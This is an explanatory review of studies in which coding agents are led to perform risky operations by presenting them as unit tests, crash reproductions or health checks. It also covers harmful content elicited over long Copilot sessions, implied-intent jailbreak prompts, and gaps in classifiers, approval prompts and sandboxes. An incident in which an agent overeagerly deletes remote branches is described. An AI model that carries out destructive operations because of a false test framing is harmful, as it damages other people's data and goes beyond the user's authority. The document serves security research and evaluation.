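# Harmful operations presented to coding agents as debugging or testing tasks

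## How a coding agent comes to run or refuse an operation

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and edit files and run commands on a computer. Programmers use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to fix bugs, write tests and maintain software. Unlike a chatbot that only produces text, a coding agent can delete files or change system settings, and these changes remain after the conversation ends. Developers therefore train the underlying models to decline certain operations.

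Whether a model refuses an operation can depend on how the request describes it. Plenty of legitimate software work looks destructive out of context. Tests create and delete files, and engineers crash programs on purpose to learn why they fail. A person can therefore request a risky operation directly, with no surrounding task, or present it as a step in a unit test, a crash reproduction or a health check. A request's task frame is its account of what the operation is for. In *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines*, Ge, Sun and colleagues (2026) recast risky operations as testing and debugging tasks and revised the versions that failed. They found that agents ran more of the operations framed this way than when asked directly.

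### The agent loop

The model inside a coding agent produces only text, and a surrounding program, the harness, turns some of that text into action. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents and found that they all use variations on one cycle, which alternates between generating the model's output and executing what the model proposes. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of code and gives the model one tool, a command line.

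Bolin (2026) describes how Codex comes to run a command in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, the current working directory and descriptions of the available tools. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message, and control then goes back to the user.

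A short request can set off a long chain of commands. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests. The agent might then run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The user chooses none of these commands. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back. A risky operation may therefore never appear in the request, and a model that accepted the task can still decline at any later call.

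### Acting with the user's permissions

A coding agent on a personal computer normally works through its user's account, so the operating system applies the same checks to the agent's commands as to those the user types. Anthropic says Claude Code can run any command that the user could run from the command line. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, reviewing code, running commands and operating development tools used to require a person. That person would often have known things about the machine that nobody writes into a request, such as which folder a colleague still relies on.

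Permission in this technical sense is what the computer allows, which can differ from the user's authority, meaning what the user has a right to have done. For example, a programmer's account on a shared server may be able to delete a colleague's files even though the programmer has no right to delete them. The agent inherits all of the account's permissions, but it has to infer the user's authority from the request, the conversation and any files it reads.

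### One command, three requests

Take an operation that looks harmless: deleting a directory called `run-output` inside a project folder. An agent might receive the instruction in three ways.

- The outright request: the user tells the agent to delete the directory and gives no reason.
- The genuine test: the user asks the agent to run a test that writes temporary files into `run-output` on the user's own machine, and to delete the directory afterwards so that the next run starts clean.
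- The invented test: the user sends the same words as in the genuine test, but no such test exists, and the directory holds the only copy of a colleague's measurements.

The command is the same in each case, but the cases differ in authority (whether this user may have the directory deleted) and consequence (what would be lost with it). The outright request doesn't establish either, since people delete their own folders every day. The two test requests are worded identically, so an agent can't tell them apart by reading them more carefully.

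An agent can use its tools to investigate a request, though this tells it more about what the operation would do than about whether the user has the authority to order it. It can search the project for the test, list the contents of the directory and check whether version control, the system that records a project's history, has a copy of them. A missing test would be a good reason to stop and ask, but it would not prove deceit, since the user may mean a test on another branch or one that nobody has written yet. A file listing can show that the directory contains measurements, but not what the user and the colleague agreed about them.

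The consequence here is also hard to reverse. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it, so that the user can undo the edit. But Anthropic warns that this mechanism does not track files that shell commands modify, and an agent would ordinarily use a shell command to delete a directory. Anthropic's *File checkpointing*, which documents the equivalent feature in the company's developer kit, also lists directory deletion among the changes that rewinding does not undo.

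### Three points at which an operation can stop

The agent can delete `run-output` only if the model proposes the command, any check on it then allows it, and the environment in which the command runs permits the deletion.

The model can refuse by returning a message instead of a tool call, which leaves the harness with nothing to run. Until it inspects the project, the model has only the prompt to go on, so it cannot distinguish a genuine test from an invented one described in the same words. If it declines both, an honest programmer loses a routine cleanup step, which is a false refusal. If it accepts both, the colleague loses the measurements. Training can make the model more or less likely to accept such requests, but it cannot enable the model to tell identical prompts apart.

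After the model issues a tool call, a person or a guardrail can still block it. A guardrail is a separate check on what an agent is about to do, made by fixed rules or another model. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it edits a file or runs a shell command. OpenAI's Codex sends approval prompts to a person by default, but the user can send them to a reviewing agent instead, or turn them off with a separate setting.

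Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study in which one prompt, partway through, showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell to about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures in support of its own product, and the testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects. Even so, the decline over a session is consistent with people becoming less careful as they answer repeated prompts.

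The classifier may mistake a task description for consent to a harmful operation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, while the harness strips out the agent's own prose and the output of tools. In a test on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, the classifier let 17% through. The sample is small, but in most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger and then wrongly treated something in the session as consent. A user who describes a genuine test with a cleanup step is consenting to the cleanup, but the classifier receives the same description when the test is invented. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that risky actions may pass when the user's intent is ambiguous or when the classifier lacks context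 about the environment. In the directory example, the user's authority is ambiguous and the classifier lacks context about the operation's consequences.

The last obstacle is the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a running program can reach, regardless of a command's stated purpose. In OpenAI's Codex, the sandbox determines what the agent can technically do, and a separate approval policy determines when it must ask. By default, Codex has no network access and can write only within a limited area, typically the current project.

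Those limits would not protect `run-output`. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes three built-in profiles: one allows only reading, one allows writing inside the project and the system's temporary directories, and one removes the restrictions altogether. The second profile permits deleting a project directory, because that is a write inside the project. It would block the deletion of a directory elsewhere on the machine, whether the test was genuine or invented. Barbaste and colleagues add that Codex keeps the folder that stores a project's version history read-only even when the project is writable. The user could then usually restore files that were in that history, but not measurements that nobody had committed to it.

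Barbaste and colleagues found no operating-system sandbox in the default configuration of five of the eleven systems they studied (Aider, Mistral Vibe, OpenClaw, OpenCode and Pi). Claude Code has one, but the user has to switch it on. Pi's developers deliberately left out a sandbox, arguing that users could mistake a partial one for a real security boundary. Pi's built-in tools run with the user's full permissions and no approval step, so the model's refusal is the main safeguard against a harmful request unless the user installs an extension or runs the whole agent in isolation.

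### Counting what happened

A study of these agents needs to record more than what the agent answered. Ge and colleagues sort every attempt into one of three exclusive outcomes, and the same division is useful for reading other experiments:

- A refusal is a request that the agent declines in words.
- An execution miss is a case in which the agent does not refuse, but the operation does not take place either.
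- A verified execution is a case in which logs or file changes show that the operation took place.

The evidence for a verified execution comes from the state of the machine. If an agent reports that it deleted `run-output` but the directory is still there, the case is a miss. If the directory is gone, the case is a verified execution, whatever the agent says it did. Papers often call the share of verified executions the attack success rate.

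Suppose a researcher gives each of two agents the request to delete the directory 200 times, 100 times directly and 100 times as the cleanup step of a made-up test. The user never has the right to delete the directory. The numbers below are hypothetical, and both agents respond identically to the direct request.

| Outcome per 100 requests | Direct request, either agent | Invented test, agent A | Invented test, agent B |
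|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Execution miss | 5 | 34 | 5 |
| Verified execution | 55 | 56 | 85 |

The refusal rate falls from 40% to 10% for both agents. Agent B deletes 30 more of the target directories, but agent A deletes only one more, because nearly all the requests it stopped refusing ended in misses. Perhaps it misread the longer instructions, deleted the wrong path or kept looking for a test file that did not exist. A paper that reported only refusals would describe the two agents as equally affected by the task frame. Ge and colleagues found a similar gap in one configuration where they added the task frame and made no revisions. Refusals fell by 30.67 percentage points, while verified execution rose by 0.67.

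Ge and colleagues interpret a high share of misses as a limit of skill that hides a security gap. If so, a more capable model in place of agent A could produce the results of agent B. But a miss can also mean that a safeguard worked, since these definitions count a deletion blocked by a sandbox as a miss. The total does not distinguish agent errors from blocked operations, so it is necessary to check the logs to find out why an operation failed.

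Verified execution counts the operations an agent performs, not all of which are harmful. When the test is genuine, for example, everyone wants `run-output` deleted. The rate measures harm only to the extent that the researchers chose operations the agent shouldn't perform, and most experiments run in disposable environments where nobody loses anything.

### Who supplies a false frame

The user lied in the invented test, but a task frame can also be false when the user is honest. The source of the error affects which of the obstacles help.

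A dishonest user puts the false explanation in the request itself. Asking this user for approval achieves nothing, because the user made up the test. The lie does little damage when the user has the authority to do everything their account permits, such as deleting their own files on their own laptop. It matters when the account can reach things that belong to others, or when the operation harms someone outside the machine.

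A third party can place the false account in material that the agent reads. For example, the setup notes of a project downloaded from the internet might describe deleting `run-output` as a standard step before testing. This is prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions planted by someone other than the user. The user never asked for the deletion and would probably object to it, so an approval prompt has some value here if the user reads it. Anthropic's classifier is also better able to judge the command than when the user lies, because it receives the command and a user message that does not mention a deletion, but never the planted text.

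Sometimes the user truthfully describes a real test, but a configuration file points it at a shared directory instead of a temporary one. Anthropic lists such honest mistakes among four reasons why an agent may take a dangerous action. Its example is an agent that believes a resource belongs to a test when others share it. The other three reasons are prompt injection, a model that pursues a goal of its own, and overeagerness, in which the agent goes further than the user would approve. The list doesn't include dishonest users, which is understandable because Anthropic's system is built to hold an agent to its user's intentions.

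Overeagerness and honest mistakes can be hard to tell apart in practice. In a case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated lines of development in a code project. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the local copies. The request contained no lie that a better-trained model could have detected. With a misconfigured test, by contrast, the agent can often find the decisive evidence before it runs the cleanup, because the path to the shared directory is in the configuration file.

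## Risky operations requested as tests, crash reproductions and health checks

The experiment by Ge and colleagues is the most direct test so far of whether presenting an operation as a debugging or testing task changes what a coding agent does. Verified execution was more common with this framing than with direct requests in every configuration tested, though the size of the increase varied widely. The false explanation always came from the user, so the experiment doesn't cover planted instructions or honest mistakes.

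### The pool of operations

The operations come from the *RedCode* benchmark (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024). RedCode-Exec, the part of the benchmark on running code, has 25 risky scenarios in eight domains, including operating systems, file systems, websites and program logic. Each scenario has 30 operations, for a total of 750. Each operation is written as Python code, a short summary in plain English and a step-by-step description. Twelve scenarios come from earlier safety benchmarks and thirteen from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws.

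The scenarios differ greatly in severity. One deletes files that a Linux machine needs to manage its user accounts, and another redefines an everyday command so that it erases files. Among the milder ones, one looks up values in a list that contains the same key twice, and another runs a program that has no branch for unexpected input. Guo and colleagues mark nine of the 25 scenarios as "buggy code". Running such code once in a disposable environment harms nobody, but it can become dangerous when someone builds it into a working system, for instance if a company protects its customers' passwords with a weak encryption program.

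Guo and colleagues gave these operations to 19 combinations of agent and model. Each test ran in a container, an isolated environment with the necessary files and processes already in place, and a script inspected the result. The script checked whether a file still existed after a request to delete it, and searched the output for a word from the file after a request to read it. Agents refused most often when an operation involved the operating system or the file system, and much less often when the code was merely buggy.

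The script searched for phrases such as "I am sorry" before it checked whether the operation had taken place, and it counted any match as a refusal. An agent that apologised and then deleted the file anyway would have counted as refusing. Ge and colleagues kept the scenarios but checked for evidence of the operation first, so they would have counted the same case as a verified execution.

### From one direct request to eight revisions

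Ge and colleagues tested two commercial agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, and three academic frameworks. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions. CodeAct acts by writing and running code. OpenCodeInterpreter also writes and runs code, but has fixed rules that block certain commands. The team paired ReAct and CodeAct mostly with large general models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and OpenCodeInterpreter with three small models that its developers had trained for it. They tested each of the resulting fourteen configurations on operations written as code and described in text.

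For each operation, the agent first received one direct request. Another model, GPT-4.1, then rewrote the request with one of four task frames:

- A unit test is a small check on one piece of a program.
- A regression test guards against the return of a fault that someone has already fixed.
- A crash reproduction repeats a failure so that an engineer can diagnose it.
- A validation confirms an assumption about the system, as in a routine health check.

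If the agent refused, or agreed but did not perform the operation, GPT-4.1 revised the request without changing the operation. There were two rounds of up to four revisions each, and the process stopped after the first verified execution. The final results therefore compare a single direct request with a framed request plus up to eight revisions.

### Direct requests that already worked

Three configurations show how much the results vary. The figures are percentages of the operations given as code. Each cell gives the result of the direct request, then the result at the end of the process.

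| Agent and model | Refusal | Execution miss | Verified execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.1 | 17.19 → 2.28 | 3.16 → 1.05 | 79.65 → 96.67 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 28.30 → 7.55 | 1.89 → 0.00 | 69.81 → 92.45 |
| ReAct, GPT-5.1 | 12.00 → 0.53 | 4.13 → 15.34 | 83.87 → 84.13 |

Codex CLI and ReAct ran the same model here, and both refused far less by the end, but only Codex CLI performed many more of the operations. With ReAct, misses replaced almost all the lost refusals, and the share of operations performed rose only from 83.87% to 84.13%, or two operations out of 750.

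The results for the commercial agents come from fewer operations than the full pool. Ge and colleagues report that Codex CLI's verified executions rose from 454 to 551, which implies a total of 570 operations. The Claude Code percentages are consistent with a sample of only 53 operations, with executions rising from 37 to 49. An increase that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the small sample leaves the exact rates uncertain.

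All three agents had already performed more than two thirds of the operations when the user simply asked. *RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also reports high rates for direct requests on the plain-English versions, between 55% and 63% for four of the five agents tested, including the commercial assistants Cursor and Codeium. The agents' training may have left them too permissive, or many of the operations may not have deserved a refusal.

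The content of the pool supports the second explanation, at least in part. A programmer who asks an agent to run a flawed lookup function is making an ordinary request, and declining it would be a false refusal. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that agents may be less likely to refuse an operation whose effects are limited or superficial. They also found some of the smallest gains in scenarios that listed files, calculated taxes or looked up values. They attribute this largely to a ceiling effect, meaning that execution rates were already too high to rise much further. The 96.67% for Codex CLI therefore covers both the deletion of system files and code that is merely badly written, so it does not measure the share of dangerous acts that the agent would carry out.

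The operations that an agent refused at first are better evidence than the pool as a whole, because something about the direct request had led the model to decline. Codex CLI refused 98 of 570 direct requests, but only 13 by the end of the process, after the user had described the work differently.

### The mislabelled averages

When asked directly, agents executed an average of 44.36% of operations given as code and 28.02% of those given as text, across the twelve configurations that used a research framework. Ge and colleagues mistakenly present these two headline figures as refusal rates. They report that verified execution afterwards reached 73.61% for code and 53.93% for text. The table below gives the relevant results, in per cent, so that the averages can be recalculated.

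| Framework and model | Code: refused, direct | Code: executed, direct | Code: executed, final | Text: refused, direct | Text: executed, direct | Text: executed, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, GPT-4o | 38.27 | 60.40 | 93.70 | 55.97 | 37.92 | 89.58 |
| ReAct, GPT-4.1 | 20.13 | 75.60 | 89.70 | 49.47 | 45.73 | 74.40 |
| ReAct, GPT-5.1 | 12.00 | 83.87 | 84.13 | 85.90 | 11.79 | 40.26 |
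| ReAct, DeepSeek-V3 | 15.87 | 73.87 | 92.00 | 44.67 | 51.20 | 86.80 |
| ReAct, DeepSeek-Coder | 58.54 | 34.38 | 53.33 | 13.20 | 60.67 | 66.40 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, DeepSeekCoder 6.7B | 46.53 | 14.27 | 68.80 | 47.73 | 17.47 | 29.20 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, CodeLlama 7B | 32.13 | 5.73 | 62.40 | 44.81 | 22.59 | 26.67 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, CodeLlama 13B | 35.60 | 12.67 | 59.13 | 21.48 | 15.93 | 30.00 |
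| CodeAct, GPT-4o | 48.29 | 22.51 | 45.20 | 81.71 | 7.61 | 39.79 |
| CodeAct, GPT-4.1 | 57.67 | 13.58 | 80.38 | 89.33 | 3.20 | 43.39 |
| CodeAct, GPT-5.1 | 29.72 | 59.09 | 71.51 | 48.70 | 24.07 | 40.19 |
| CodeAct, DeepSeek-V3 | 10.53 | 76.40 | 83.04 | 44.59 | 38.05 | 68.45 |
| Sum | 405.28 | 532.37 | 883.32 | 627.56 | 336.23 | 635.13 |
| Sum ÷ 12 | **33.77** | **44.36** | **73.61** | **52.30** | **28.02** | **52.93** |

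On average, agents refused 33.77% of direct requests given as code and 52.30% of those given as text. The final execution rate on text is 52.93%, one percentage point below the published 53.93%. The paper's averages for the three frameworks, weighted by the number of configurations, also come to 52.93%, which confirms the lower number.

Ge and colleagues subtract 44.36 from 73.61 and describe the result, 29.25 points, as the gap between what agents refuse and what they do. Correctly labeled, it is the average rise in verified execution between the single direct request and the end of the process. The central finding still holds as a before-and-after comparison, but the agents were more cautious on text than the paper says. They declined more than half of the direct text requests, nearly twice the stated share. By the end of the process, refusals on text had fallen by 42.72 points, while verified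 execution had risen by 24.91 points and misses by the remaining 17.81.

The same results table contains other errors. For CodeAct with GPT-5.1 on code, the three outcomes of the direct request add up to 103%. For CodeAct with GPT-4o, the table lists a 65.78-point rise in execution, but the execution figures it gives differ by only 22.69 points. These errors do not overturn the general pattern, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on any single row.

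A rise in execution also doesn't always mean that an agent abandoned a refusal. OpenCodeInterpreter with CodeLlama 7B refused 32.13% of direct requests on code, yet its execution rate rose by 56.67 points. Even if every refusal had turned into an execution, more than 24 points would remain, and those must come from operations that the agent had accepted the first time but failed to carry out. For this small model, the framed and revised requests worked partly as better instructions, and a gain of that kind is weak evidence of how cautious the agent is.

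### Code and plain language

The corrected refusal rates conflict with an earlier finding. In the RedCode paper, Guo and colleagues report that agents refused operations written as code more often than the same operations in plain language. GPT-3.5 in the ReAct framework, for example, refused 19.07% of operations given as code, 10% given as short summaries and 5.33% given as step-by-step descriptions. The researchers suggest that text seems less risky because the agent has to interpret it before anything runs.

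In those results, summaries drew fewer refusals than code but also led to fewer executions. GPT-3.5 performed 79.33% of the operations given as code, 69.07% of those given as summaries and 88.4% of those given as detailed descriptions. Guo and colleagues think the agent performed more operations from detailed descriptions than from summaries because the descriptions gave it clear instructions.

In the experiment by Ge and colleagues, by contrast, ten of the twelve research configurations refused direct requests more often in text than in code. The gap was widest for ReAct with GPT-5.1, which refused 12.00% of the operations as code and 85.90% as text. Newer models cannot fully explain the difference between the two studies, because only half of the twelve configurations use models that the RedCode study did not test. GPT-4o, which both studies tested, also refused more often in text in this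 experiment. Neither study isolates the cause.

Other results in the RedCode paper are also evidence against a general rule. In a separate part of the benchmark, Guo and colleagues asked models to write malicious programs, given a function's name and a description of what it should do. Most of the models rarely refused, although earlier benchmarks had found that models reject plain-language requests for malware. The code-like format drew fewer refusals here but more in the tests on running code. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen collections of malicious coding requests, including RedCode, and concludes that refusal rates from different collections are not directly comparable. Whether an agent is more careful with code or with words seems to depend on the model and the task.

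### What the frame did without revisions

The final results for the fourteen configurations include the effects of both the task frame and the repeated revision, so they cannot show which produced the increase. To separate the two, Ge and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. They tested only one configuration, ReAct with GPT-4o on operations given as code. In the table, "for refusals" and "for misses" are the two kinds of revision, each designed for that type of failure.

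| Request | Refusal (%) | Verified execution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 38.27 | 60.40 |
| Task frame, no revisions | 7.60 | 61.07 |
| All frames, revisions for misses only | 11.11 | 85.19 |
| All frames, revisions for refusals only | 3.70 | 90.00 |
| Unit tests only, both kinds of revision | 3.70 | 87.04 |
| Regression tests only, both kinds | 2.22 | 73.33 |
| Crash reproductions only, both kinds | 0.00 | 88.89 |
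| Health checks only, both kinds | 0.74 | 90.00 |
| All frames, both kinds | 0.00 | 93.70 |

The first two rows compare one direct attempt with one framed attempt, so they come closest to isolating the effect of the frame. The percentages fit the full pool of 750 operations, which would mean that refusals dropped from 287 to 57, misses rose from 10 to 235, and verified executions went from 453 to 458. Calling the work a test removed most of this agent's refusals, but the five additional verified executions could easily be chance.

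The RedCode paper reports a similar, smaller result. Guo and colleagues removed the alarming words from the web addresses in a scenario where an agent visits a harmful website. OpenCodeInterpreter's refusal rate fell from 23% to 0.8%, but its execution rate rose only from 52.5% to 59.16%.

How worrying the result is depends on what happened in the 235 misses. The high execution rates after revision suggest that the agent was capable of many of these operations. The RedCode study, which examined its own misses, found that some agents explained the code instead of running it, some wrongly decided that a file or web address did not exist, and some "repaired" the code so that its risky effect disappeared. An agent that accepts a test but removes the dangerous step has behaved safely, whether or not anyone designed it to. The published totals do not show how many of the 235 cases were of this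 kind.

With a single frame, the agent carried out between 87% and 90% of the operations whether they were presented as unit tests, crash reproductions or health checks, and differences that small don't support a ranking. It carried out only 73.33% of those presented as regression tests. Refusals can't account for the shortfall, because the agent refused just 2.22% of the regression-test requests. It accepted about a quarter of them but failed to carry out the operations.

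The top of the table is hard to compare with the rest because the percentages cannot come from sets of the same size, although Ge and colleagues state that the results before and after their process cover the same operations. No whole number of executions out of 750 gives 93.70%, since 702 would be 93.60% and 703 would be 93.73%. All the rows with revisions fit a set of 270 operations, of which 253 would be 93.70%, but the direct result of 60.40% is impossible with 270.

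The row with revisions for refusals only shows the same problem. After the frame alone, 7.60% of requests still ended in refusal. Turning all of these into executions would raise the execution rate from 61.07% to 68.67%, not the reported 90.00%. Either the agent also got further attempts at operations it had missed, or the two rows cover different operations. If the smaller set contained easier operations, part of the rise from 61.07% to 93.70% did not come from revision. The paper does not report enough to tell how large that part is.

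### One attempt against many

Even with identical operations, the final comparison would favour the revised requests, because they had more chances to succeed. Suppose an agent performs an operation 30% of the time, however the user words the request, and each attempt is independent. All eight attempts in a series would fail about 6% of the time (0.7⁸), so at least one would succeed about 94% of the time, compared with 30% for a single direct request.

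Research on jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals, has run into the same difficulty. *Fair ASR* (2026) cites several recent studies in which success depended strongly on the number of attempts, and argues for comparing methods with equal numbers of requests to the model. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers repeated unchanged requests and found an apparent success rate of 100% when they only searched the answers for words of refusal, and 50% when another model evaluated the answers. Both papers concern jailbreaks in general rather than coding agents, but they suggest an obvious control for the experiment by Ge and colleagues, which is to send the direct request eight times as well, rather than once as in the published comparison.

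However, real attempts are not independent, because an agent that refuses an operation once will often refuse it again for the same reason. In the RedCodeAgent study, Guo and colleagues allowed each of four older methods of rewording requests up to three rounds of rewording and three further requests to OpenCodeInterpreter. The extra attempts raised verified execution by 4 to 12 percentage points. The best of the four methods went from 54.69% to 59.14%, whereas three independent attempts at 54.69% would have reached about 91%. If retries helped as little in the newer experiment, they would explain only part of its 33-point rise.

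Ge and colleagues can also reply that they gave three rival methods the same number of attempts as their own method. Two adapt chatbot jailbreaks, and the third adds a persuasive sentence before the original request. All three often reduced refusals, but their gains in execution were small or unstable, and in several domains execution fell. If only the number of attempts mattered, the rivals should have gained about as much as Ge and colleagues' method.

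This shows that the content of the revised requests mattered, but not that the *testing frame* was the reason. Ge and colleagues attribute the rivals' poor results to jailbreak wording, which can garble the instructions an agent needs to carry out a task. A method that keeps the instructions clear would have an advantage over those rivals with any plausible story, or with none. The persuasive sentence is not a neutral control either, because the RedCode study found that it made some agents refuse more often than they refused plain code. Two further comparisons would help: repeated direct requests, and repeated revisions that improve the instructions without claiming that the work is a test.

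This distinction may matter less to a security engineer. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) criticises reporting only a method's best result, but concedes that the best result captures what an attacker can do. A dishonest user can ask nine times and needs to succeed only once. By that reasoning, 93.70% is a reasonable estimate of a persistent user's success rate with this agent on these operations, subject to the doubt about which operations they were. 61.07% is a better estimate of how an agent responds the first time someone describes an operation as a test.

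### Limits and later work

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that one benchmark cannot represent every risk that coding agents pose, and that a container differs from a working computer in its tools, network access, permissions and policies. They check for one predefined effect per operation, so they can miss partial harm, such as a deletion that removes only some of the target files. They also started each run in a fresh container, so their results don't show how an agent responds to a risky operation late in a long session.

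Three repetitions of the full process with ReAct tested whether chance had affected the results. The averages were stable, with final execution at 98.89% and a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus one point. But these runs don't match any ReAct row in the main results. They imply that the agent performed about 88% of the direct requests, while the highest ReAct rate in the main table is 83.87%. The repetitions therefore show that some version of the experiment gives steady results, but not that each published row would.

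Direct execution rates also vary between studies that use nearly the same operations. In the RedCodeAgent study, OpenCodeInterpreter performed 55.46% of the operations when asked directly in plain language. In the newer experiment, the three versions of OpenCodeInterpreter performed between 15.93% and 22.59%. The earlier study used 27 scenarios instead of 25, and the underlying models may have differed, but the wide gap suggests that the set-up affects the direct execution rate at least as much as the wording does.

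The newest models in the experiment, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released successors. The results therefore cannot show how often agents in use in late 2026 would perform the same operations. They also do not establish a trend. When the operations were written as code, GPT-5.1 refused fewer direct requests than GPT-4o in both ReAct and CodeAct. When they were written as text, it refused more in ReAct and fewer in CodeAct.

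No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. *CIBER* (2026) reused RedCode's 25 scenarios, but tested two agents against other kinds of attack. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) also verifies harm by coding agents, but its requests have an innocent overall goal. One realistic example is an instruction to "prepare the directory for a clean run", which a careless agent could interpret too broadly. The benchmark studies vague wording from honest users, so its results cannot confirm or refute a finding about false explanations.

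The closest later work is *CARI* (2026), in which agents encounter malicious requests while dealing with a failing test. It pairs each malicious request with a legitimate engineering request that arrives in the same way. For example, it pairs deleting the records of an agent's actions with deleting outdated files from a cache. Ge and colleagues had no such pairs, so their experiment can show that an agent performed an operation it had earlier refused, but not whether a stricter agent would also have refused programmers with real tests to run.

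## Harmful requests made in one step and over a long coding session

*Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (Kumar and Maple, 2026) compared harmful requests made in one step with the same requests made during a longer coding session, a comparison that Ge and colleagues had not made. Four models refused almost all of the requests when they were made in one step but answered every one during the session. The models wrote their answers as text in a file, so the study concerns harmful content, not operations that an agent runs on a machine.

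### The Copilot experiment

Kumar and Maple used GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, inside the editor Visual Studio Code between April and June 2026. Copilot lets users choose the underlying model, and the researchers tested two from Google (Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6). They took 204 harmful requests from three public collections. Of these requests, 78 concern programming, such as writing malware, and the other 126 cover harmful behaviour more broadly.

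Each model received all 204 requests under four conditions, which gives 816 results per condition.

| Condition | What the model received | Harmful answers out of 816 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct chat | The request itself | 8 |
| Reading from a file | An instruction to read the request from a data file and answer it | 8 |
| One-step code fix | An instruction to repair code by adding the harmful answer | 8 |
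| Full session | An engineering task over several exchanges, in which the harmful text was data for the agent to fill in | 816 |

The researchers supplied only the requests, and the models wrote the answers. An answer counted as harmful only if it was specific and usable and did what the request asked. Refusals, warnings, partial answers and general discussion did not count. In each short condition, all eight harmful answers were responses to the programming requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave four, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave two and each Claude model gave one.

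The direct chat results show that the models normally decline these requests. Reading the request from a file tests whether a model is less careful when the request arrives as data, and the code fix tests whether it is less careful when the answer belongs inside code. Neither change increased the number of harmful requests the models complied with. But in the ablation by Ge and colleagues, framing the operations as tasks was enough on its own to remove most of one agent's refusals. The type of request may explain the difference, since many of the operations Ge and colleagues tested were merely flawed code, whereas Kumar and Maple used plainly harmful requests.

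### What the comparison leaves open

Kumar and Maple conclude that the multi-turn workflow caused the failure, but their experiment supports only the narrower claim that something in the full session made the difference. Unlike the one-step code fix, the session included a history of ordinary work, repeated routine edits and pressure to improve a score. No condition includes one of these without the others. A researcher could start to separate them by running the same session with no score, mentioning the score in a one-step request, or making a direct request at the end of a long, unrelated session.

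The "long" session also took only about six exchanges to produce the first harmful text, and Kumar and Maple did not look for the smallest number that would work.

The result of 816 out of 816 is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers describe one fresh session for each model in each condition, with the requests added in batches. After the first harmful batch, each model had its own earlier answers in its context, so the 204 answers from one session are not independent trials. If each session counts as a single trial, the result is four successes out of four, and the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends down to 40%. The same problem may affect the short conditions, because a model that has just refused several requests may be more likely to refuse the next.

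Two expert raters, working independently and without knowing which model had written each answer, judged all 816 answers harmful. They rated only answers from the full session, all of which the researchers had already found harmful in an initial check. Because the set contained no refusals or harmless answers, the perfect agreement doesn't show how strictly the raters would have judged a borderline case.

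The researchers also did not test whether any of the code worked, so the experiment has no equivalent of a verified execution. The text did end up in a file, which is firmer evidence than a promise in the chat. A sandbox would have done little to prevent this kind of harm, because coding agents are supposed to write files inside a project. Kumar and Maple instead recommend checks that cover written files and whole sessions.

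Other researchers will find the result hard to repeat because Kumar and Maple withheld the exact wording and the harmful output to prevent misuse, and because Copilot's hidden instructions and filters may change at any time. Kumar and Maple also tested models from only two companies, Anthropic and Google.

### Malicious intent implied by software context

*Smoke and Mirrors* (Ouyang, Chen and colleagues, March 2025) reported that software context could weaken a model's refusals. It introduced CodeJailbreaker, a method that keeps the instruction innocent and implies the malicious purpose through the surrounding software context, and compared it with requests that stated the purpose outright. The seven models tested dated from 2023 and 2024 and included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each received a single prompt and had no tools, so the study did not test coding agents.

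The table gives average percentages across the seven models. "Matching code" means the model wrote code that did what the malicious request described.

| Task | Not refused, purpose stated | Not refused, purpose implied | Matching code, purpose stated | Matching code, purpose implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a program from a description | 49.37 | 79.12 | 42.62 | 64.76 |
| Complete a function | 75.39 | 92.06 | 64.28 | 82.94 |
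| Fill a gap in existing code | 96.20 | 98.21 | 74.77 | 79.24 |

Implying a malicious purpose instead of stating it greatly reduced refusals when the model had to write the whole program. It made almost no difference when the model had to fill a gap in existing code, because the models already refused fewer than 4% of the requests that stated the purpose openly. The three tasks used different requests (182, 36 and 64 of them), so the table can't establish that the existing code itself lowered the refusal rate, though it is consistent with that explanation.

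The effect varied by model. With the implied purpose, GPT-4's non-refusal rate on whole programs rose from 36% to 81%, while that of CodeLlama 13B, a small coding model, fell from 50% to 45%. The implied prompts also gave the model a professional role and firmer instructions about its output, either of which could have contributed to the increase.

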